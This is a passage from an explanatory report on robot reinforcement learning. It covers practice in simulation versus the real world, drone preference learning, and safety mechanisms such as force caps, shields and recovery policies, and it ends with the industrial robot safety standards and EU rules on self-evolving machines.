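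In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without any human reward labels. A person had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. People had also recorded 400 demonstrations, written the list of tasks and specified when each was possible. FIND removes most of the routine work, but someone has to stay nearby. It also suits only tasks that the robot can undo. The laundry robot could crumple a folded shirt and start again, but a robot couldn't do the same after peeling a potato.

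Other systems use software to automate resets. In ENPIRE, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), AI coding agents write the reward and the reset programs, with safety limits, before training starts. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that policies trained with ENPIRE reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins. In Zero2Skill, a vision-language model checks a new image after each reset, and the system retries a failed reset before it calls an operator.

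### Teaching a drone to loop in simulation

A simulator makes it easy to run many attempts, but it doesn't show what people prefer. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues combined simulated practice with human comparisons to teach a drone the powerloop, a vertical loop flown repeatedly. A person watched pairs of simulated flights and picked the better one. The team trained five reward models on these choices and used PPO to train the policy. Training ran for about 30 million simulated steps. At the laundry robot's 50 commands a second, that would take a real machine about a week of non-stop movement, not counting time lost to crashes.

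Their method, REC, changes the usual formula to allow for uncertainty. Each reward model predicts an average score and a standard deviation for a flight, and the probability that a person prefers flight A to flight B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average A − average B) / √(deviation A² + deviation B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and both deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. With deviations of 2, it falls to 64%, so the model can express that it isn't sure. The program also adds random noise to the reward where the five models disagree, which encourages the drone to explore those movements. Before each retraining, it resets the model that did worst on the newest comparisons.

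With 1,000 comparisons, REC reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on a detailed hand-written reward, while the earlier method, Preference PPO, reached 55.2%. A program made these comparisons by checking which flight earned more of the hand-written reward, so the percentages measure how well each method recovers that reward, not how much people like the flights. The hand-written reward agreed with human choices only 60.7% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

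In a separate run, a person made the 1,000 comparisons. Policies from both kinds of training also flew a real drone when Merk and colleagues transferred them without further practice. This is good evidence that people can teach a physical robot a matter of style without watching it practise. But drone flight suits simulation unusually well, because a drone in the air touches nothing and engineers can model its motors and aerodynamics accurately.

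### Should robots practise in simulation or in the real world?

The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models. Language models first imitated huge amounts of text, then became more reliable by practising on problems with checkable answers. Vedder says most of their training computation now goes into this practice. Robots are still at the imitation stage and have the same trouble with reliability. People could correct the robot whenever it fails, as in HG-DAgger, but Vedder considers doing this for every new task untenable.

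Vedder therefore wants engineers to rebuild real scenes in a traditional simulator, let the robot practise there, and then return it to the real world. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win. The simulator is the weak point in the analogy with maths problems, because a push that works in simulation may fail on a real table, whereas a correct maths answer is still correct outside training.

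Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines this *sim-to-real gap* as the difference between what happens next in the simulator and in reality after the same action. Suppose a robot pushes a box, which starts sliding at half a metre a second. If the friction coefficient is 0.3 in the simulator but 0.2 in reality, the simulated box stops after about 4 centimetres, while the real one slides more than 6. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time in simulation and 10.8% on the real arm.

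Eric Jang, then a roboticist at Google, once opposed simulation and spent three years on a project whose robots practised almost entirely in the real world. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, Jang (2021) says the experience changed his mind, even though the project succeeded. One reason is that a laboratory often has to collect its data again after changing its code, which is easy only in simulation. Jang also mentions safety and the trouble of maintaining thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

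Real-world practice avoids the gap between simulation and reality. Zhou and colleagues argue that it lets a robot adapt directly to complicated physics and learn skills that were previously infeasible. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect experience at work and improve from it. He thinks this cycle could begin very soon, and sooner if the first jobs are narrow. According to a summary of his appearance on the Automated podcast, collecting data in the real world is more practical than many researchers assumed.

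Levine's company is built on this idea, so the prediction isn't neutral, but RECAP's results with laundry and espresso support it. The results don't yet show that robots can improve while doing useful work, because people were labelling the attempts. Vedder's plan lets the robot practise without supervision, but somebody has to build an accurate simulation first.

In *Recova* (2026), AI agents use a digital copy of the scene, where mistakes are harmless, to look for ways to recover from failures. They then test and refine these on the real robot. Experience from four real workstations raised average success by 53.7 percentage points to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, the share of attempts that needed human help fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth.

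### Contact, cloth and liquids

Simulation works best when the robot's own body matters more than the objects around it, as in flying and walking. Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe how to train a walking robot in two stages. A "teacher" policy first practises in simulation with information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction and terrain. A "student" policy then learns to walk without that information, using only recent readings from its joints and motion sensors. If the real floor is slippery, those readings show it, and the student can adjust.

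Simulation also works well for rigid objects that the robot only has to pick up and put down. In *RESET* (2026), a coding agent writes a control program, tests it in a simulated reconstruction of the scene and revises it when it fails. When one program left the robot holding an apple beside a bowl, the agent replaced a single arm movement with a series of attempts at decreasing heights, and the revised program got the apple into the bowl. The final programs ran unchanged on four kinds of real robot, on tasks such as stacking cups.

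Real practice has an advantage over simulation when parts fit tightly. As a plug scrapes against the edge of a socket, a simulation error of a fraction of a millimetre or a slightly wrong friction value can change whether the plug goes in. The Ethernet robot learned to press and wiggle the plug from two hours of real contact, which may be less time than engineers would need to model the connector. Simulated practice can still help with looser contact. In the drawer experiment, it nearly doubled success on the real arm, though only to 20%, when the simulator's own measurement was the reward.

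Cloth is difficult for both simulators and learned judges. A simulator has to calculate how every part of a shirt bends, stretches and rubs against the other layers, and small errors grow with each fold. In a test of how well Robometer, a learned judge, detects failed attempts, it scored 0.81 on average, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 on folding a towel, its lowest score across seven tasks. These are good reasons to train laundry robots with real shirts and human judgments.

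Liquids and loose grains pose a similar problem for a simulator, which has to model thousands of particles or a moving surface correctly. Zhai and colleagues' robot learned to scoop rice by practising with real rice, and succeeded in all ten final trials without extra human help. They didn't train the same skill in simulation, so the result doesn't show that simulation would have failed. Judging the result may be easier than with cloth, since Robometer scored 0.83 at detecting failures when a robot poured pebbles. The harder part is the reset, especially with liquids, because spilled water has to be wiped up, while rice can go back into the bowl.

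## How do safety limits shape the data a robot collects?

A robot can tear shirts and bend plugs when it practises with real ones. Laboratories therefore put several layers of protection between the policy and the world, and every layer changes the data the robot learns from. A limit that prevents hard collisions also keeps them out of the replay buffer, so the robot may never learn how bad they are.

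### Force and speed limits

Many learned policies don't control the motors directly. In HIL-SERL, the policy usually sends a target ten times a second, and a conventional controller pulls the arm towards it 1,000 times a second. The controller acts like a spring with a damper:

force = stiffness × distance to the target + damping × rate at which that distance changes

Suppose the policy sets a target 5 centimetres below the surface of a table. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the spring part alone would press on the table with 100 newtons. *SERL*, the earlier system that HIL-SERL takes its controller from, prevents this by capping the distance in the formula. With a cap of 5 millimetres, the spring part can't exceed 10 newtons, wherever the policy puts the target.

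Limiting the policy's own commands instead would make learning very slow. A fragile circuit board may call for a cap of a few micrometres. If the arm could move only 10 micrometres per command, it would need 10,000 commands, or nearly 17 minutes, to travel 10 centimetres. The controller makes 100 updates per command, so applying the same cap to each update lets the arm move a millimetre per command and cover the distance in ten seconds. The cap still holds when the arm presses on something.

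The approach seems to work on delicate parts. After HIL-SERL policies assembled a computer's motherboard, the computer booted, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that training had not damaged the components.

The cap can also give different commands the same effect. A target 5 centimetres inside the table and one 5 millimetres inside it lead to the same gentle touch. If the buffer stores the policy's commands, the Q-function can correctly learn that both are harmless with this controller, but the same policy could break something on a robot with a stiffer controller and no cap.

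A cap on the distance to a target can't provide protection in every task. The arm has to accelerate fast to flip an object in a pan or whip a block out of a Jenga tower. For these tasks, Luo and colleagues let the policy command forces instead of targets, so the cap has no effect.

Low speed gives people time to react. Nexi, the robot in the TAMER case study, drove at 7.5 centimetres a second, so it travelled only 6 centimetres during a slow human reaction of 0.8 seconds. A gripper moving at half a metre a second would travel 40 centimetres in that time. But a laundry robot that practises slowly never records how a sleeve whips round when the arm moves fast. If engineers raise the speed after training, the robot enters situations that are missing from its data.

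### Boundaries and stop buttons

A workspace boundary keeps the arm inside a box, so the value function has to extrapolate outside it. The recorded region can be tiny. In HIL-SERL's memory-card task, the starting positions varied by 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction. Luo and colleagues recorded positions relative to where the hand started, so the policy can work elsewhere on the table, provided the slot is in the same place relative to the hand.

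Limiting where a robot's arm can move doesn't keep the objects it touches within bounds. In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a robot kicked a ball across uneven turf. The ball could roll out of bounds while the arm was still well inside its own limits, and someone then had to fetch it.

A stop button lets a person react to dangers that nobody anticipated, but it can leave a gap in the data. Knox and colleagues describe a remote for the robot Nexi with one button that made the robot stand still and also switched off training. If Nexi drove towards a wall and the trainer pressed only this button, the program recorded no disapproval of the driving. To record disapproval, the trainer also had to press the minus button, when stopping the robot was more urgent.

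A takeover device records the person's correction but not the accident that the correction prevented. An unnecessary takeover looks much the same in the data as one that saved the robot.

### Staying near trusted behaviour

Training can also keep the policy close to the behaviour in its data, as RECAP and the RL-token method do. New recordings then cover only behaviour similar to what was already recorded.

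*BEE* (2026) adjusts the width of this band for each direction of movement. It uses human takeovers to train a model of how a person would correct an action proposed by a vision-language-action model, and how consistent those corrections are. If people always lift the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways by varying amounts, the policy gets little freedom in height and more sideways. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, the method succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the RL-token method. It also needed the fewest takeovers on the real tasks, but neither result measures damage.

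A robot that stays close to demonstrated behaviour is only as safe as the demonstrations. If the people who demonstrated laundry folding pulled hard on the cloth, a robot that closely imitates their movements will also pull hard.

### A limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning puts harm into the objective as a separate quantity. At each step, a cost c is 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

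maximise the expected sum of γ^t × reward

subject to the expected sum of γ_risk^t × c ≤ ε

where γ_risk is a discount factor for harm and ε is the permitted amount. A common way to solve this is to subtract λ × harm from the reward and to raise λ whenever harm exceeds the limit.

A policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose ε allows damage in 1% of attempts, and one shirt in ten is silk while the rest are cotton. A policy that never damages cotton but tears 10% of the silk shirts meets the limit exactly. Even if the risk is the same for every shirt, a policy at the limit tears an average of ten shirts in 1,000 attempts.

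Discounting can also understate risk. With γ_risk = 0.8, a collision certain to happen in ten steps counts as only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The limit describes the policy that training should produce, so a learner that starts with no information about the danger may exceed the limit many times before it learns to stay within it.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tried to reduce these early violations by using two policies. One pursues the task and ignores safety, and the other only tries to get out of danger. The method works like this:

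1. People record examples of violations before practice begins, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.
2. A danger estimate learns from these examples how likely a violation is after each action.
3. During practice, the task policy proposes an action. If its estimated danger exceeds ε, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The danger estimate and both policies keep learning from what happens.

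The danger estimate learns much as a Q-function does, with the target

c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × estimated danger at the next step

If a collision is certain and γ_risk is 0.8, the risk estimate is 1 at the collision, 0.8 one step earlier and 0.33 five steps earlier. With a threshold of ε = 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the collision. At ten commands a second, the robot has half a second to avoid the collision.

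Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated settings and on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They measured successes per violation. On the physical robot, this ratio was about three times as high as with the next best method, over three training runs each. The ratio is useful for comparing methods in research, but it is a poor measure of whether a robot is safe enough to use, because it would also triple if the robot succeeded three times as often and collided just as often as before.

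In a simulated task in which an arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, the method did much worse without the recorded violations. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough, although the main experiments used 20,000. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the danger estimate had detected the problem, but the policy couldn't prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a person at such moments.

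### Which action should the computer record?

Suppose the laundry robot proposes to yank a sleeve, the recovery policy pulls it gently instead, and the sleeve ends up flat. The computer can record this result as the outcome of the yank or of the gentle pull.

Recovery RL trains its danger estimate on the gentle pull that the robot carried out, but trains its task policy as if the yank had produced the flat sleeve. This is reasonable because proposing a yank does lead to a flat sleeve while the protection is active. When the researchers trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely succeeded. They explain that the policy then can't connect its proposals with their results and may keep proposing unsafe actions.

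*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value function on the action the robot executed rather than the one its policy proposed, because otherwise the value function credits outcomes to actions the robot never took. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which action to store depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods must store the proposed action, while off-policy methods can store either one and treat the safe replacement as expert advice.

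If the data stores the action the robot proposed, the robot may come to depend on the system that protects it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), in which a "shield" replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, concludes that the shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained with a shield but without any signal about blocked actions violated the safety rules more often after researchers removed the shield than policies that had never had one.

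The remedy was to tell the learner when the shield blocked an action. With a strict shield and a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, the learner committed significantly fewer violations after the shield was removed. The laundry robot would likewise be penalized for proposing the yank, even though the shield blocked it.

A shield can also be too strict. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield may block the best safe action. The robot then never tries that action, so the data it collects can't show that blocking it was a mistake.

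### Fewer failures on a real arm

Li and colleagues adapted the two-policy idea to robots that already know a task from demonstrations. Their method, FARL, replaces the single danger estimate with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. If the predicted harm is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy and the world model stay fixed during practice because failures are too rare to retrain them reliably.

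The researchers tested three tasks on a Franka arm: pushing an object around a wall as if it were fragile, pushing an object while a person moved a decorative flower into the way, and kicking the ball. For each task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes recording successes, escapes from near-failures, and failures they deliberately steered the robot into. The robot then practised for 50 attempts.

FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than Uni-O4, which uses the same kind of training without protection. The researchers counted failing steps, so one long collision counts more than a brief touch. They also report that performance rose by 11.3%, but the average returns are less favourable, so that figure alone could wrongly suggest that the protection had no drawbacks.

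| Task | Uni-O4 before practice | Uni-O4 after practice | FARL before practice | FARL after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing around a wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Pushing past a moving flower | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Kicking a ball | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The experiment is good evidence that FARL prevents failures, but weak evidence that it speeds up learning. The 11.3% is FARL's average gain over its own starting level, and Uni-O4 gained 15% by the same calculation. FARL finished higher than Uni-O4 on two of the three tasks, but it started higher on all three, and the returns varied a lot between attempts.

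In simulation, FARL reduced the number of attempts with a failure by 43.6% on average, but each task still had hundreds or thousands of them over a million steps of practice. When the researchers replaced FARL's world model with the simpler danger estimate from Recovery RL, failures in the ball task rose by 92%. Predicting several steps ahead probably helps most when an object keeps moving after the robot lets go of it.

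### What 300 clean attempts prove

Good protection removes the examples from which a robot would learn about danger. Suppose an unprotected laundry robot would damage something in one attempt out of 50, and an operator prevents 95% of these accidents. Damage then occurs in one attempt out of 1,000. Without the operator, 300 attempts would produce about six examples of damage. With the operator, the chance of seeing none at all is

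0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Safety limits will most likely produce a data set in which nothing goes wrong. A model trained only on this data to estimate danger could assign zero danger to every movement and be correct for every movement in the data.

The clean record also says less about safety than it seems to. To find the highest damage rate that is still reasonably compatible with 300 clean attempts, statisticians look for the rate p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

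(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The attempts show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 1%, a limit ten times the actual rate in the example. A robot with a 1% accident rate that folded ten shirts a day would have an accident every ten days on average.

The laboratory would need about 3,000 clean attempts to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 200 seconds per shirt and 30 seconds per reset, these would take 192 hours. All the attempts would also have to use the same policy under the same conditions. The policy keeps changing during training, so attempts from the first day provide little evidence about the policy that the laboratory installs.

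A large fleet of robots has rare accidents sooner than a small one, and the estimate of danger improves only because those accidents really happen. In one day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing phone boxes. If an accident happened once in every 1,000 attempts, they would have had about ten that day.

### Making failures on purpose

The alternative is to stage failures where they do little harm. In its wall task, FARL treated a sturdy block as fragile, so a collision could provide an example of failure without breaking anything. The robot learns what leads to a collision, but not how much force would crack a glass.

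*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that ordinary demonstrations rarely include situations a robot has to recover from. When real failures are too costly or unsafe, researchers can use a generative model to turn a recording of a successful attempt into one of a failure, then pair it with a correction. A filter removes physically implausible pairs. *Recova* rehearses recoveries in a digital copy of the scene. If the real robot runs into a failure it cannot resolve, a person demonstrates the solution, which becomes training data.

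*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned video model. For each candidate action, the model predicts the coming images, a classifier checks whether they show success, and another small network estimates the probability of unwanted contact. The policy then trains on both results. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo had the highest average rates of success and of safe success across five tasks. The policy can learn from thousands of simulated collisions without damaging the robot. How useful this training is depends on how well the model predicts contact, and rare kinds of contact are the hardest to predict because the recordings contain few examples of them.

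### When a stop looks like an ending

Safety limits also cut attempts short, and the training method has to account for the reason. In an off-policy method such as *OHP-RL*, each recorded step carries a marker that shows whether the attempt ended there. If it did, the training target leaves out the value of the next situation. That is correct after a success but wrong if an operator stops a promising attempt because it is lunchtime. Suppose success earns 1, every other step earns 0, the discount factor γ is 0.98 and the next situation has a value of 0.8. The target for the interrupted step should be 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, but marking the attempt as ended makes it 0.

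| Why the attempt stopped | Suitable treatment | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | Give the reward and count no future value | 1 |
| Time ran out or the operator took a break | Keep the value of the next situation | 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78 |
| The robot broke something | Give a penalty and count no future value | Below 0 |
| A person stopped the robot before it could break something | Give a penalty that the engineer has to choose | Depends on the penalty |

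If the program treats the lunch break as an ordinary ending, it sets the target to 0 instead of 0.78, and the robot learns to avoid a good position. If it treats a stop before an accident as an interruption, it sets the target to 0.78, and the robot learns to value a dangerous position.

The error can even teach the robot to act dangerously. Suppose a person stops the laundry robot after 2,000 steps for swinging an arm at a lamp, and the program records an ordinary ending without a penalty. The robot loses 2,000 points, compared with about 5,000 for a typical success, so it would learn to swing at the lamp early. Recovery RL ends an attempt when a violation occurs and gives zero reward from then on, which discourages violations only if the robot could otherwise have expected positive rewards. A robot that loses points for time needs an explicit penalty for violations. The scheme used by Amin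 and colleagues supplies one if someone marks the stopped attempt as a failure.

### Rating an action before it happens

People often react to what they think a robot is about to do. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, compare this with shouting at a child who is clearly about to walk into a dangerous street. They wanted a robot to learn from such reactions so that it could avoid accidents without having to experience them first.

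In their prototype, Nexi announced its next action, such as "left", while still carrying out the current one. The trainer had the usual two buttons for past behaviour and two more for the announced action. If the trainer rejected "left", the program stored the planned action, the predicted situation in which Nexi would perform it, and the negative reward. The program added this example to the same data as ordinary feedback and corrected for reaction time in the same way.

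This addresses the missing failures directly, because the robot gets a negative example without actually failing. It would also save time, since Knox and colleagues noticed that Nexi took a long while to get back to where it had been after a bad movement. But they had built only a prototype and had not yet run the experiments comparing training with and without the extra buttons.

The idea would be hard to apply to a robot that issues 50 commands a second, because nobody could follow that many announcements. The laundry model writes its next sub-task in words, which a person could read and reject. That would stop a robot from putting a wool jumper in the wrong pile, but not from pulling too hard, because an instruction like "fold the left sleeve" doesn't specify the force. The label would also be a person's prediction, so a nervous trainer could teach the robot to avoid safe movements.

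### Preference or fixed limit?

Engineers can treat safety as a preference to weigh against speed, or as a limit that no amount of speed can override. OHP-RL treats it as a preference. One advantage is that people can object to behavior nobody thought to rule out in advance, such as the robot's sideways slide near the bell, which a limit on force alone wouldn't have prevented. Asking people explicitly to compare behaviors for carefulness can also bring out such objections.

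A robot can violate a preference if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Suppose breaking a cup loses 1,000 points, and a faster movement gains two points per attempt but breaks one cup in 1,000 attempts. The expected loss is one point per attempt, so the faster movement still scores higher. OHP-RL has a related weakness. Its Q-function measures success at the task, so a risky shortcut that works will weaken the preference against it.

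Fixed limits also have problems. Somebody has to choose a quantity that the robot can measure, and a limit of zero contact would rule out folding. Training one policy to both respect a limit and complete the task can also work poorly. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, three standard methods of this kind started from the same trained policy as FARL but ended with far lower returns. On one pushing task, the best of them scored 421, while FARL scored 4,594. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that such methods were sensitive to the size of the penalty for harm. Both groups were promoting their own alternatives, but both sets of results support keeping the limit outside the task policy.

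The two approaches suit different kinds of harm. A force that could injure someone should have a fixed limit in the controller, where training can't change it. How gently to handle a cotton shirt is a matter of taste and is better left to training, because a fixed limit strict enough for silk would make the robot needlessly slow with cotton.

### Rules for robots that share space with people

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for companies that install robots in a workplace. The installer has to assess the risks of the whole application, including the gripper and whatever it holds, because a robot that is safe when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife.

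Where people and robots work side by side, the installer can have the robot slow down or stop when someone approaches, or limit the force of any contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets contact limits for each part of the body, and the 2025 standard incorporates its guidance. If a robot traps part of someone's body, the force may not exceed 140 newtons on the hand or 65 newtons on the face. A brief knock to the hand may be twice as strong, but the specification gives no higher value for the face. Pressure has separate limits because even the 10 newtons from the controller example could hurt someone if the robot were holding a pin.

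These limits apply regardless of how the robot learned to move. But a risk assessment covers a particular application, and a policy that keeps learning can change its behaviour after the assessment. It is much easier to show that such a robot is safe if its force, speed and workspace limits are in a separate system that training can't alter.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) addresses learning more directly. It replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover changes that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

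The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learned system performs a safety function. The rule would probably cover a danger estimate that kept learning after installation if people relied on it to prevent injuries. It might not cover a laundry policy that kept learning within fixed, conventional limits.
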